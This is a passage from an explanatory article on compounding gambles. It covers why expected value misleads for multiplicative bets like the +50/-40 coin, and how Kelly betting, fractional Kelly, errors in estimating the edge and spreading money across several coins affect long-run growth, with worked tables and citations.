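A player can also win most rounds and still probably lose money. In *Concentration Occurs on the Log-scale* (Koolen, 2023), a player wins nine rounds in ten, but a win adds only 10 percent to the player's money and a loss takes away 75 percent. The expected growth factor is 1.015 a round, so $1 has an expected value of about $3 million after 1,000 rounds. However, the chance of having at least $1 by then is about one in 27,000. The game's growth rate is −0.053 a round, almost the same as the coin's.

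### Where the expected value comes from

Heads contributes 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 to the expected value of each toss, and tails contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, for a total of 1.05. Heads therefore supplies 0.75/1.05, or five sevenths, of the expected value. Over many tosses, most of the expected value comes from sequences in which about five sevenths of the tosses are heads, which is about 71 heads in 100 tosses.

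The table shows how much of the expected value of 131 comes from the luckiest runs.

| Heads in 100 tosses | Final wealth | Chance of at least this many | Share of expected value from these runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 1.26 | 13.6 percent | 99.97 percent |
| 62 | 307 | 1.0 percent | 98 percent |
| 71 | 1.17 million | 1 in 62,000 | 59 percent |
| 80 | 4.5 billion | 1 in 1.8 billion | 3 percent |

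More than half of the expected value of 131 comes from runs that occur once in 62,000 attempts. The 86 percent of runs that lose money contribute less than 0.05 to it.

Runs with even more heads pay more but add little to the expected payoff, because their probability falls faster than their payoff rises. The two changes balance near 71 heads. Going from 71 to 72 multiplies the payoff by 2.5 and the probability by 29/72, or about 0.40, so their product hardly changes.

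This makes the expected value hard to find by experiment. Clark University's *Random multiplicative processes*, a physics exercise based on a 1990 tutorial by Sidney Redner, warns students that a simulation's average will fluctuate greatly until the simulation has sampled enough of the rare events. For 100 tosses of the +50/−40 coin, the variance of final wealth is about 21 million times the square of its expected value. Estimating the expected value with a standard error of 10 percent would therefore take about two billion simulated players, while estimating the median takes only a few thousand.

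### Why wealth almost surely tends to zero

By the law of large numbers, the average of many independent draws from the same distribution converges to the expected value of one draw. The law applies to sums, so the proof for a multiplicative gamble starts by taking logarithms, which turn products into sums.

1. Each head adds ln 1.5 = 0.405 to the logarithm of wealth, and each tail adds ln 0.6 = −0.511.
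2. The two are equally likely, so the expected change per toss is (0.405 − 0.511)/2 = −0.053. This is the growth rate.
3. By the law of large numbers, the logarithm of final wealth divided by the number of tosses n converges to −0.053 with probability 1.
4. From some toss onwards, this average therefore stays below −0.05. Wealth is then less than e^(−0.05n) times the stake, which tends to zero as n grows.

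A player stays ahead only if more than 55.7 percent of tosses land heads, but the proportion of heads settles at 50 percent over many tosses.

In mathematics, "almost surely" means "with probability 1", which allows exceptions. A coin could land heads forever, or land heads 60 percent of the time in the long run, and the player's wealth would grow without limit. Infinitely many such sequences exist, but together they have probability zero.

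Luck can hide the decline for many tosses, and the proof doesn't establish how many. After n tosses, the logarithm of wealth has an expected value of −0.053n and a standard deviation of 0.458√n. The expected decline grows faster than the standard deviation but is smaller until about 76 tosses. At that point, a player whose luck is one standard deviation better than average just breaks even. By 300 tosses, breaking even takes luck two standard deviations better than average.

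Many players therefore prosper for a while. The chance of having at least 100 times the stake at some point is between 8 and 10 percent. (The growth factor raised to the power 0.507 averages 1, so wealth raised to that power is a fair game, which limits how often it can reach a high level.) Players who never stop, however, will almost surely lose.

A quantity can tend to zero in practically every case while its expected value tends to infinity. Young shows how with a simpler game, in which a player repeatedly stakes everything on a fair coin that pays double or nothing. After N rounds the player has 2^N times the original stake with probability 1/2^N and nothing otherwise, so the expected value is always exactly the original stake. Yet a player who keeps going loses everything with probability 1. The whole expected value comes from the one winning sequence, whose probability halves each time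 its prize doubles. With the +50/−40 coin, the prizes grow faster than their probabilities shrink, so the expected value rises without limit.

### The mistake in the usual argument

Multiplying the expected growth factors gives the correct expected value, 1.05¹⁰⁰, but that number does not describe what will probably happen to a player. The expected value is usually close to the typical result when many small independent gains and losses are added, but the two can differ by any factor when growth factors are multiplied.

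Even textbooks have confused additive with multiplicative repetition. Peters and Gell-Mann quote *Elementary Decision Theory* (1959), in which Herman Chernoff and Lincoln Moses advise readers to repeat a game with a favourable expected value as often as they can because their money is eventually "bound to increase". That is true of the additive version of the coin, which pays 50 on heads and costs 40 on tails. After 100 tosses, a player who can go into debt along the way is ahead with 45 or more heads, which has a probability of 86.4 percent. In the multiplicative version, the player is behind with 55 or fewer heads, which by symmetry has the same probability.

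The advice fails for the multiplicative gamble because the law of large numbers applies to the logarithm of wealth, whose expected change is negative. (Physicists call a quantity non-ergodic when its average over many parallel runs differs from its average along one long run; a later section takes up what follows from this for decision theory.)

This doesn't show that a single toss is a bad bet, or that a player must stake everything. In a public lecture, *Time for a Change*, Peters (2012) used the same coin to ask what fraction to bet. The growth rate is positive if the fraction is small enough.

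### Double or nothing at 60 percent

The gap between expected value and typical result is widest when a loss takes everything. A bet that doubles the stake with probability 60 percent and otherwise loses it has an expected growth factor of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. That is an average gain of 20 percent a round, four times that of the +50/−40 coin. But a player who stakes everything each time must win every round to have anything left.

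| Rounds | Chance of having anything left | Wealth if so | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 percent | 2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 36 percent | 4 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 7.8 percent | 32 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.6 percent | 1,024 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 0.0037 percent | 1,048,576 | 38.3 |

After 20 rounds the expected value is about 38 times the stake, but the chance of having anything left is 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000. (Koolen's game has nearly the same odds by coincidence.) If 27,000 people played, on average about one would have a little over a million times the stake and the others would have nothing. Averaged over all the players, that one person's winnings come to about 38 times the stake each.

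The median player has doubled the stake after one round and has nothing after two. On average the game lasts two and a half rounds. The geometric mean return is −100 percent, and the growth rate is the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity.

A player who has won 19 times holds 524,288 times the stake, and one more bet has an expected value of 629,146 times the stake. Betting again has a higher expected value than stopping after any number of wins, so a player who always follows expected value keeps betting until they go broke, which happens with probability 1. Expected value also gives no reason to plan to stop after a fixed number of rounds, such as 20, because playing one more always has a higher expected value.

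Ruin can also make expected values misleading when they are calculated one round at a time, even if nothing compounds. Baumann and colleagues describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points for each delivery and loses 1 point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but carries a 1 percent chance that somebody in a crowd destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route looks better because it averages about 89 points a trip, compared with 80 for the safe one. But a robot that always takes the direct route will make about 100 trips on average before it is destroyed, so its expected total can't exceed about 8,900 points, however long the job lasts. The safe route passes that total after 112 trips, and its expected total is already the higher of the two after about two dozen. The expected value of the whole job therefore correctly favours the safe route for longer jobs,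 and only the per-trip average is misleading, whereas in double or nothing even the expected value of the whole sequence always favours another round.

### How long can a group keep up with the expected value?

The expected value is the average over infinitely many players. If N players each toss their own +50/−40 coin every round and keep their own winnings, the group's average wealth follows the expected value only for a number of rounds proportional to ln N.

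The group's average stays close to the expected value only as long as the group probably includes someone with about five sevenths heads, because such runs supply most of the expected value. The chance of a run like that falls by about 9 percent with each extra toss, so the number of players needed grows exponentially with the number of tosses. The time for which the average of N players stays close to the expected value therefore grows with the logarithm of N.

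Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The sum of log-normal variates in geometric Brownian motion*, put the changeover at about 2 ln N/σ² rounds, where σ² is the variance of the log returns. For the coin σ² is 0.21, which gives 9.5 ln N: 22 rounds for 10 players, 44 for 100, 88 for 10,000 and 132 for a million. If all eight billion people on Earth played, their average would leave the expected value behind after about 217 rounds. Squaring the number of players only doubles the time. (The formula treats the log returns as normally distributed. Using the coin's own probabilities gives 10.5 ln N, about a tenth longer.)

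These estimates are generous. Peters and Adamou's simpler test, based on when the group average stops being close to the expected value with high probability, gives half the time. Peters and Klein (2012), in *Ergodicity breaking in geometric Brownian motion*, simulated groups of 1 to 1,024 members with a mean return and volatility close to the coin's. They recorded when the median group average first differed from the expected value by as much as the starting wealth. For a group of N members, this took about 9.5 + 3.9 ln N rounds, or roughly 9 for a single player and 36 for a group of 1,024. Each doubling of the group added fewer than three rounds.

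The blogger Collins simulated 10,000 people who each started with $100 and tossed the coin 100 times. The average at the end was $16,697, compared with an expected value of $13,150, but the median was 52 cents. Eighty-six percent of the players had lost money, and 54 percent had less than a dollar. One player had $117,183,281, or 70 percent of the group's total.

A player who gets 71 heads ends with exactly that sum. The chance that anyone in a group of 10,000 does that well is only about 15 percent. Without this player, the average would have been about $4,980, well below the expected value. Collins's graph of average wealth appears to confirm the 5 percent growth rate only because of a lucky result that most simulations of this size would not produce.

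The concentration of wealth also explains what happens next. While everyone has similar amounts, good and bad tosses largely cancel across the group. Once one player has most of the money, the average rises and falls with that player's coin. Peters and Adamou derive an exact formula for this in continuous time, where μ is the growth rate of the expected value and σ the volatility. The logarithm of the group's average wealth grows at an expected rate of:

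μ − (σ²/2) × E[(sum of squared wealths)/(total wealth)²]

E denotes the expected value of the fraction. With equal wealths the fraction is 1/N, so a large group has almost no volatility drag. If one person owns everything, the fraction is 1 and the group has the full drag. In Collins's simulation the fraction rose from 0.0001 at the start to at least 0.49 after 100 rounds, because one person then held 70 percent of the wealth and the square of 70 percent is 0.49. By that point the group had about half the full drag.

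Collins continued the simulation to 1,000 rounds. Average wealth peaked around round 400 and then fell to $24, less than a quarter of its starting level, while the expected value exceeded 10²³ dollars. The richest player had $242,000, or 98.5 percent of the total. By round 2,000, even the richest had a tiny fraction of a cent. Peters and Adamou adapt a formula from the physics of disordered magnets to describe this later stage. For 10,000 players of the coin gamble, the formula predicts a peak near round 350 and a return to the starting level near round 1,000, close to what Collins found.

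Peters and Klein prove that the average wealth of any finite group eventually grows at the same rate as a single player's wealth. The average cannot exceed the wealth of the richest member. The logarithm of that member's wealth exceeds the logarithm of the typical player's by an amount that grows roughly with the square root of time, while the logarithm of the typical player's wealth falls in proportion to time. The average therefore eventually falls too, and a larger group only delays this. Only in an infinite group would the average grow at the expected-value rate forever.

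These results assume that players keep their own money. If a group shares its winnings after every round, the results differ because sharing prevents the concentration of wealth that lowers the average.

### The same pattern in individual shares

The mean lifetime return of individual stocks is far higher than the median. Bessembinder (2026), in *One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets*, calculated what an investor would have earned by holding each of 29,754 American stocks for as long as it traded between 1926 and 2025. The mean return was 30,621 percent and the median was −6.9 percent. Only 48.2 percent of the stocks made any money.

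A single company raises this mean much as the luckiest player raises Collins's average. Altria, a tobacco company, had the highest return of any stock, turning $1 into $4,421,136 over the century. Averaged over all 29,754 stocks, that return adds about 14,900 percentage points to the mean, nearly half of the total.

Gains measured in dollars are also concentrated. Bessembinder compares shareholders' wealth with what they would have had in Treasury bills, short-term loans to the US government. By this measure the stock market created $91 trillion, and 46 of the 29,081 firms account for half of it. Investors in 59 percent of the firms would have done better with Treasury bills. *Do stocks outperform Treasury bills?*, the W. P. Carey School of Business' summary of Bessembinder's research, reports a similar pattern outside the United States, where 57.4 percent of stocks returned less than Treasury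 bills between 1991 and 2020, compared with 55.2 percent of American stocks.

Compounding can produce results like these even if every stock has a good expected return. Suppose a stock's price follows geometric Brownian motion and its expected value grows at 10 percent a year, continuously compounded. The median price then grows at 10 percent minus half the annual variance, so it falls once volatility exceeds 45 percent a year. The table shows the results after 20 years at two levels of volatility.

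| Annual volatility | Expected value of 1 | Median | Chance of a gain | Chance of beating the expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 7.4 | 5.0 | 96 percent | 33 percent |
| 50 percent | 7.4 | 0.61 | 41 percent | 13 percent |

A distribution is positively skewed when it has a long tail of high values. Farago and Hjalmarsson (2023) show in *Long-Horizon Stock Returns Are Positively Skewed* that compounding alone creates strong to extreme skewness over long periods, and that the amount of skewness depends mainly on the volatility of a single period. In the example above, the usual measure of skewness, which is zero for a symmetric distribution, is 4.7 at 20 percent volatility and about 1,800 at 50 percent. Farago and Hjalmarsson also find that, under reasonable assumptions, returns over more than five years are positively skewed for portfolios as well as single stocks, so the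 mean is a poor guide to what an investor will typically get.

Compounding explains only part of the skewness in real stocks' lifetime returns. *Do stocks outperform Treasury bills?* (Bessembinder, 2018) attributes it both to compounding and to skewness already present in monthly returns. Unlike runs of a single gamble, companies also differ in their prospects and in how long they last. According to Morningstar, the average stock in the new study traded for 11.7 years and the median stock for only 6.8. The 30 stocks with the highest lifetime returns had a fairly ordinary median return of 13 percent a year, but they traded for almost 94 years on average, and much of their advantage came from compounding for that long.

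Comparing stocks within single decades reduces the effect of lifespan. In the first six decades of Bessembinder's data, the median stock's return over a decade averaged 63.6 percent. In the last four decades it averaged 5.8 percent, although the market as a whole did well. Bessembinder attributes the drop partly to the many young, small companies that joined the market in the 1970s and 1980s, a lot of which failed. Whether compounding produces a poor median therefore depends on how volatile the companies are and how many of them fail.

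Farago and Hjalmarsson (2019), in *Compound Returns*, calculate that holding just a few stocks instead of one greatly improves an investor's long-run prospects, so investors need not worry much about missing the few great winners.

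## How much of one's wealth should be staked each time?

A player who stakes a quarter of their wealth on every toss of the +50/−40 coin makes money. Starting from 100, this player stakes 25 and has 112.5 after heads or 90 after tails. A head and a tail, in either order, turn 100 into 101.25. A player who stakes everything has 90 after the same two tosses.

If the player stakes a fraction f, heads multiplies wealth by 1 + 0.5f and tails multiplies it by 1 − 0.4f. One of each multiplies it by:

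(1 + 0.5f)(1 − 0.4f) = 1 + 0.1f − 0.2f² = 1 + 0.2f(0.5 − f)

The term 0.2f(0.5 − f) is zero when the stake is 0 or 50 percent of wealth, positive in between, and negative above 50 percent. It is largest halfway, at 25 percent, where the geometric mean return is √1.0125 − 1, or 0.62 percent a toss. The growth rate is half the logarithm of the whole product, so it peaks at the same stake. The table gives wealth after 100 tosses as a multiple of starting wealth.

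| Stake | Geometric mean return | Median | Expected value | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 percent | 0.47 percent | 1.59 | 1.86 | 82 percent |
| 25 percent | 0.62 percent | 1.86 | 3.46 | 69 percent |
| 37.5 percent | 0.47 percent | 1.59 | 6.41 | 62 percent |
| 50 percent | 0 | 1.00 | 11.8 | 46 percent |
| 75 percent | −1.9 percent | 0.15 | 39.7 | 31 percent |
| 100 percent | −5.1 percent | 0.005 | 131 | 14 percent |

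The expected value rises with the stake, so maximizing it means staking all of one's wealth each time, but the median stops rising once the stake reaches 25 percent.

The arithmetic mean return is proportional to the stake, while volatility drag is proportional to the square of the stake. Halving the stake halves the mean return but cuts the drag to a quarter. So whenever the expected value is positive, wealth grows if the stake is small enough. Hakobyan and Lototsky (2025), in *Optimal Betting*, prove this for repeated independent bets that cannot lose more than the stake.

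The player has to reset the stake after every toss, to 28.1 after a first head or 22.5 after a first tail. Someone who stakes 25 once and leaves it to compound over repeated tosses will almost surely lose nearly all of it and end up with the 75 they kept aside.

### Kelly's formula

Gamblers call the fraction that gives the highest growth rate the Kelly stake, after John Kelly of Bell Labs. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, derived it for even-money bets and then for more general odds. Suppose a bet pays b for every unit staked with probability p, and otherwise loses the stake. Then:

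growth rate = p ln(1 + bf) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

1. The slope of this curve is pb/(1 + bf) − (1 − p)/(1 − f).
2. At the peak the slope is zero, so pb(1 − f) = (1 − p)(1 + bf).
3. Multiplying out and cancelling the pbf on each side leaves pb − (1 − p) = bf.
4. Dividing by b gives the Kelly stake:

f = p − (1 − p)/b

The slope falls steadily as f rises, so the curve has only one peak. If the formula gives a negative number, the bet has a negative expected value and the best stake is zero. Tepelyan and Lam (2026) point out in *Efficient Multivariate Kelly Optimization Reveals Sigmoidal Scaling Laws* that the Kelly stake is always smaller than the probability of winning.

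Another way to write the formula is (pb − (1 − p))/b. The numerator is the edge, or expected profit per unit staked, and the denominator is the odds. For the same edge, the stake should therefore be smaller on a long shot than on a likely winner.

The double-or-nothing bet in the previous section, which wins 60 percent of the time, ruins anyone who keeps staking everything. Here b is 1, so the Kelly stake is 0.6 − 0.4, or 20 percent. The growth rate is 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 = 0.0201, a geometric mean return of about 2 percent a flip, and median wealth doubles roughly every 34 flips. Growth falls back to zero at a stake of about 39 percent. (A later section describes how people actually bet on this coin.)

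The formula assumes that a losing bet takes the whole stake, but tails on the +50/−40 coin takes only 40 percent of it. Tepelyan and Lam therefore count only the money the bettor can lose. Of every 100 staked on the coin, 40 is at risk, and heads pays 50, which is 1.25 per unit at risk. The formula then gives 0.5 − 0.5/1.25 = 0.1, so the player should risk 10 percent of their wealth, which means staking 25 percent of it. Thorp (2006) gives a shortcut in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, which is to divide the expected profit by the product of the gain and the loss. For this coin, 0.05/(0.5 × 0.4) also gives 25 percent.

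### Stakes in investments

For an investment whose price moves continuously, the half-variance rule gives the growth rate exactly. Let μ be the mean return in excess of what cash earns and σ the volatility. An investor who holds a fraction f of their wealth in the investment, and the rest in cash, grows faster than cash by:

μf − σ²f²/2

This is a parabola that peaks at the Kelly stake, f = μ/σ², where the extra growth is μ²/(2σ²). The extra growth falls back to zero at twice that stake. For the +50/−40 coin, the formula gives a Kelly stake of 0.05/0.2025, or 24.7 percent, close to the exact answer.

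μ/σ² can exceed 1, in which case the investor should borrow. Thorp, a mathematician who used Kelly stakes in blackjack and later to run an investment partnership, gives an example using the S&P 500. With a mean return of 11 percent, volatility of 15 percent and interest of 6 percent, the Kelly stake is 2.22 times the investor's wealth. At that stake, wealth grows at 11.6 percent a year, compared with 9.9 percent without borrowing.

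This advantage depends heavily on the inputs. If the investor has to pay 8 percent to borrow, the Kelly stake drops to 1.33 and the growth rate to 10.0 percent, so leverage adds almost nothing. With volatility of 20 percent, which is closer to the long American record, borrowing at 8 percent doesn't pay. The model also assumes that investors can adjust their holdings continuously. In October 1987 the S&P 500 fell about 20 percent in a day, which would have cost an investor with leverage of 2.22 about 45 percent of their wealth before they could sell.

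### What Kelly, Latané and Breiman proved

Kelly's paper is mainly about communication. A gambler receives tips on the results of games over a noisy wire and can still bet at the original odds. Kelly proved that, when the odds are fair to someone without the tips, the highest growth rate of the gambler's money equals the rate at which the wire transmits information. If the tips on an even-money game are right 60 percent of the time, the wire carries 0.029 bits per game. At the highest growth rate, the gambler's wealth then doubles 0.029 times per game, or about once every 34 games.

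Kelly also compared two gamblers who stake different fixed fractions on the same bets. The one using the Kelly stake will "with probability one, eventually get ahead and stay ahead". The proof uses the law of large numbers, as in the previous section. Each bet changes the logarithm of the ratio of the Kelly gambler's fortune to the other's by a random amount with a positive expected value, so the ratio grows without limit.

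The result assumes independent bets and gamblers who reinvest their winnings. Kelly gives the example of a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should choose the bet with the highest expected value, because his winnings add up instead of multiplying. Kelly also admits that the proof covers only rivals who bet a fixed fraction of their wealth, and leaves open how the rule performs against strategies that change over time.

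In 1959 the economist Henry Latané reached the same rule for investors who repeatedly choose among the same portfolios. He recommended the portfolio with the highest geometric mean return, because the probability that it ends up ahead of any significantly different portfolio approaches 1 as the number of periods grows.

Breiman (1961), in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, closed the gap Kelly had left by comparing the Kelly bettor with a rival who may use any strategy, including one that reacts to past wins and losses. Breiman assumed independent repetitions of the same game, finitely many outcomes and infinitely divisible money. The ratio of the rival's wealth to the Kelly bettor's almost surely converges to a finite limit whose expected value is at most 1. If the rival's total shortfall in expected growth increases without bound, the ratio tends to zero.

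Breiman's other main result concerns speed. As a target becomes more distant, no strategy has a shorter expected time to reach it than the Kelly stake. For nearer targets another strategy may be faster, but only by a number of rounds that stays below a fixed limit whatever the target. (The proof requires a technical condition on the growth factors, which most ordinary games satisfy.)

The expected number of bets needed to multiply one's wealth by a large factor is roughly the logarithm of that factor divided by the growth rate per bet. With the 60/40 coin, multiplying one's wealth by 100 takes about 229 flips at a stake of 20 percent, 306 at 10 percent and 312 at 30 percent.

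A deadline can completely change how much one should stake. Thorp imagines someone who must turn 1 into 1,024 in ten even-money bets. Only staking everything each time has any chance of success, so a Kelly bettor is certain to fail. Breiman showed that in coin tossing, as the number of bets grows, the Kelly bettor's chance of reaching a goal in time approaches the best possible chance. Breiman couldn't find the fastest strategy for reaching a fixed goal without a deadline, but conjectured that it is to bet the Kelly stake until the goal is close and then exactly enough to reach it.

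### Seven hundred favourable bets

A bettor who uses Kelly stakes can still lose almost everything over a long series of good bets. In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, Ziemba (2016) reports a simulation that he and Donald Hausch published in 1986. A bettor starts with 1,000 and makes 700 bets in succession, each with an edge of 14 percent. The bets range from a 57 percent chance at even money, where the Kelly stake is 14 percent of wealth, to a 19 percent chance at odds of 5 to 1, where it is 2.8 percent. Ziemba and Hausch ran the series 1,000 times with full Kelly stakes and with stakes half that size.

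| Final wealth | Full Kelly | Half Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 18 | 145 |
| Median | 17,269 | 8,043 |
| Mean | 48,135 | 13,069 |
| Highest | 483,883 | 111,770 |
| Runs above 1,000 | 87.0 percent | 95.4 percent |
| Runs above 10,000 | 59.8 percent | 48.0 percent |
| Runs above 100,000 | 16.6 percent | 0.1 percent |

Among full Kelly bettors, 13 percent failed to finish ahead, and the unluckiest lost 98 percent of their money. Half Kelly bettors failed to finish ahead about a third as often, but their median wealth was less than half that of full Kelly bettors. Ziemba cites these figures when conceding one of the economist Paul Samuelson's objections to the Kelly rule. A later section discusses that objection.

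The growth formula predicts medians of about 16,900 and 8,400, close to the simulated ones. But the largest results are too small for the bets Ziemba describes. About 8 percent of full Kelly runs should have ended above 483,883, and the expected value is about 311,000, more than six times the reported mean. The original program may have limited the size of bets, which would lower the best results and leave the median and the worst results almost unchanged.

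Ziemba also reports a later simulation of the same bets that fits the theory better. In its 2,000 runs, the luckiest full Kelly bettor finishes with 319 million. That single run accounts for 30 percent of the mean final wealth.

### Trading growth for safety

Fractional Kelly means staking a fixed proportion of the Kelly stake, such as half, and keeping the rest in cash. Staking slightly less than the full Kelly amount reduces growth very little, because the curve of growth against stake is flat at its peak. The variability of the results falls in proportion to the stake.

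Thorp gives formulas for this trade-off, using the continuous model and cash that earns nothing. A bettor who stakes c times the Kelly stake has c(2 − c) times the maximum growth rate. The chance that the bettor's wealth ever falls to a fraction x of its starting level is:

x^(2/c − 1)

For full Kelly the exponent is 1, so the chance of ever falling to half the starting wealth is one in two, and to a tenth, one in ten. For half Kelly the exponent is 3, so the chance of ever falling to half is one in eight. The table combines these formulas with results from the 2,000-run simulation.

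| Share of Kelly stake | Share of maximum growth | Chance of ever halving | Lowest simulated result | Runs above 1,000 | Runs above 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100 percent | 50 percent | 4 | 88 percent | 24 percent |
| Three-quarters | 94 percent | 31 percent | 56 | 93 percent | 14 percent |
| Half | 75 percent | 12.5 percent | 111 | 97 percent | 2.5 percent |
| Quarter | 44 percent | 0.8 percent | 513 | 98 percent | 0 |

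Three-quarters Kelly gives up only 6 percent of full Kelly's growth rate, and in the simulation it reached 10,000 slightly more often. But the small difference in growth rate compounds, and over 700 bets full Kelly was much more likely to produce a fortune.

Hakobyan and Lototsky suggest choosing the stake that maximizes the growth rate minus a penalty for variance. For an even-money bet that wins 75 percent of the time, the Kelly stake is 50 percent of wealth. With a penalty equal to the variance of the log return, the best stake is about 20 percent. The smaller stake lowers the growth rate from 0.13 to 0.08 per bet and the variance from 0.22 to 0.03. The bettor must still decide how large the penalty should be.

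Thorp reports that most gamblers and investors who try full Kelly find the losses along the way uncomfortably large and strongly prefer to stake about half as much.

### Why overestimating the edge is the worse mistake

Bettors rarely know their edge exactly. The growth curve is almost symmetrical near its peak, so staking one and a half times the Kelly stake reduces growth by about as much as staking half of it. But overestimating an edge usually reduces growth more than underestimating it by the same factor.

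At worst, underestimating an edge keeps a bettor out of a good bet. A bettor who estimates the edge at half its true size stakes half Kelly and still gets three-quarters of the maximum growth rate. But an estimate of twice the true edge leads to staking double Kelly, which reduces growth to zero, and with an estimate of three times the true edge, wealth shrinks at three times the maximum growth rate.

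Overbetting also brings more risk for the same growth. Staking one and a half times the Kelly amount gives the same growth rate as staking half of it, but the swings are three times as wide, and the chance of ever losing half one's money is 79 percent instead of 12.5 percent.

Thorp compares three stakes when the true edge may differ from the estimate. The growth rates below are multiples of the highest growth rate possible if the estimate were correct.

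| Stake, relative to estimated Kelly | True edge half the estimate | True edge equal to the estimate | True edge 1.5 times the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Full | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| One and a half | −0.75 | 0.75 | 2.25 |

If the three possibilities are equally likely, full Kelly still has the highest average growth rate, at 1 compared with 0.75 for either alternative. Uncertainty about the edge therefore does not by itself justify a smaller stake, at least for someone who cares only about growth. The case for a smaller stake is stronger if the estimate is probably too high.

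Thorp thinks that bettors usually overestimate their edge. People notice a betting system because its past results look good, and some of those results were luck. A system that does work attracts competitors, who reduce its profits. Hakobyan and Lototsky describe another source of bias, which Han, Yu and Mathew found in portfolios with normally distributed log returns. Putting estimated means and variances into the Kelly formula produces stakes that are too large on average. One reason is that the formula divides by the variance, so underestimating the variance raises the stake by more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

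Li (2026), in *The Axiomatic Trader*, gives a formula for the correction. Suppose that true edges vary around zero with a typical size of s, and that each estimate adds an independent error with a typical size of τ. Staking a fraction c of the estimated Kelly stake then gives an average growth rate proportional to:

cs² − c²(s² + τ²)/2

The error does not affect the first term, because it is as likely to favour a good bet as a bad one. It does increase the second term, which is the volatility drag, because it makes the stakes larger. The best fraction is:

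c = s²/(s² + τ²)

If the errors in estimating the edges are as large as the edges themselves, the bettor should stake half the Kelly amount, and staking the full amount produces no growth on average. If the errors are larger, staking the full amount loses money in the long run.

Errors of this size are common. An even-money bet on a coin that lands heads 51 percent of the time has an edge of 2 percent. After 2,500 tosses, the standard error of the estimated edge is 2 percentage points, as large as the edge itself. For a stock market that beats cash by 5 percent a year with volatility of 20 percent, the standard error is still as large as the edge after 16 years of data.

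*Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options* (Lillo, Mazzarisi and Tsaknaki, 2025) simulates an investor who misjudges the size of a stock's movements. The stock rises 50 percent or falls by a third with equal probability, and a bond pays 5 percent a round. The Kelly stake in the stock is 20 percent of wealth, which gives a geometric mean return of 5.3 percent. An investor who believes that the stock either triples or falls by two-thirds stakes 46 percent instead. This lowers the geometric mean return to 4.8 percent, which is less than the bond alone would return.

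*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) shows that a forecaster who is more accurate than the market can still lose money with Kelly stakes. The Kelly rule assumes the forecast is correct, and in a market with several possible outcomes it divides the bettor's money in proportion to the forecast probabilities. Suppose three outcomes have true probabilities of 1, 59 and 40 percent, and the market prices them at 2, 49 and 49 percent. A forecaster who says 10, 54 and 36 percent is closer to the truth than the market, measured by squared error. But this forecaster spends a tenth of their wealth on the long shot and on average loses half of that, or 5 percent of their wealth. The other two bets together make an average profit of only 4.4 percent of wealth, which doesn't cover the loss.

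*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) likewise warns that Kelly betting is risky in practice because growth drops quickly when an overestimated edge makes the stake too large. When Thorp tested a sports betting system in 1994, he allowed for this by using deliberately low estimates of the edge. In 101 days, a $50,000 bankroll made a profit of $123,000, compared with an expected profit of about $89,000. Some of the difference was probably luck, so the test doesn't show how cautious the estimates were.

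### How long is the long run?

The theorems say that the Kelly bettor eventually gets ahead, but this can take a very long time. In the continuous model, the number of rounds needed before a Kelly bettor has an 84 percent chance of being ahead of someone who stakes c times as much on the same bets is:

4σ²/(μ²(1 − c)²)

At that point the Kelly bettor's expected lead, measured in logarithms, equals one standard deviation. For a 98 percent chance of being ahead, the expected lead must be two standard deviations, which takes four times as many rounds. The table applies this to a rival who doesn't bet (c = 0) and one who stakes half Kelly (c = 0.5), using exact probabilities for the 60/40 and +50/−40 coins.

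| Gamble | Ahead of not betting | Ahead of half Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| 60/40 coin at even money | 97 flips | 390 flips |
| +50/−40 coin | 320 tosses | 1,300 tosses |
| 51/49 coin at even money | 10,000 tosses | 40,000 tosses |
| Shares that beat cash by 5 percent a year, with volatility of 20 percent | 64 years | 256 years |

The comparison takes even longer if the two bettors play separate series of the same game, because one can now get luckier tosses than the other. Thorp calculates that with the 51/49 coin, separate series require five times as many tosses against a half Kelly bettor and 13 times as many against someone who stakes one and a half times Kelly.

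In the short run the Kelly bettor is often behind. After one flip of the 60/40 coin, anyone who staked more than 20 percent has a 60 percent chance of being ahead of the Kelly bettor. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* similarly concludes that the long run can be very long for risky investments, such as business ventures and undiversified speculative shares, but is only a moderate number of rounds when risk is low.

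Smaller stakes shorten the wait to be ahead of where one started. If full Kelly gives a growth rate of 10 percent a year above cash, an investor needs 80 years for a 98 percent chance of having beaten cash. With half Kelly in the same market, this takes about 36 years. (Thorp gives 27 years, but that assumes that half Kelly also grows at 10 percent, when it would grow at 7.5 percent.)

Thorp argues that an advantage is important even if it takes a long time to show. In his example, everybody should choose a game with an edge of 1.1 percent over one with an edge of 1.0 percent, although it would take two million bets to be 84 percent sure of doing better with the larger edge. But the larger edge in this example adds no risk, whereas moving from half to full Kelly doubles the swings in wealth. With ordinary shares, an investor would probably not live long enough to be confident of ending up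 richer with full Kelly than with half Kelly.

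## Can spreading, pooling or insuring risk restore growth?

Someone who stakes everything on one +50/−40 coin each round will almost surely lose nearly all of it. If they instead divide all their money equally among three independent coins, and divide it equally again after every round, they will almost surely grow richer in the long run. Each of the three coins has the same odds and the same 5 percent mean return as the single coin.

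### Dividing wealth among several coins

With two coins, a player who has 100 puts 50 on each. Two heads give 150, two tails give 60, and a head and a tail give 75 + 30 = 105. The mixed result happens half the time, so the growth rate is:

¼ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 1.05 + ¼ ln 0.6 = −0.002

That is −0.2 percent a round, compared with −5.3 percent for one coin. With three coins, the possible growth factors are 1.5, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.6, and the growth rate becomes positive:

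⅛ ln 1.5 + ⅜ ln 1.2 + ⅜ ln 0.9 + ⅛ ln 0.6 = +0.016

| Independent coins | Growth rate per round | Wealth after 100 rounds at that rate |
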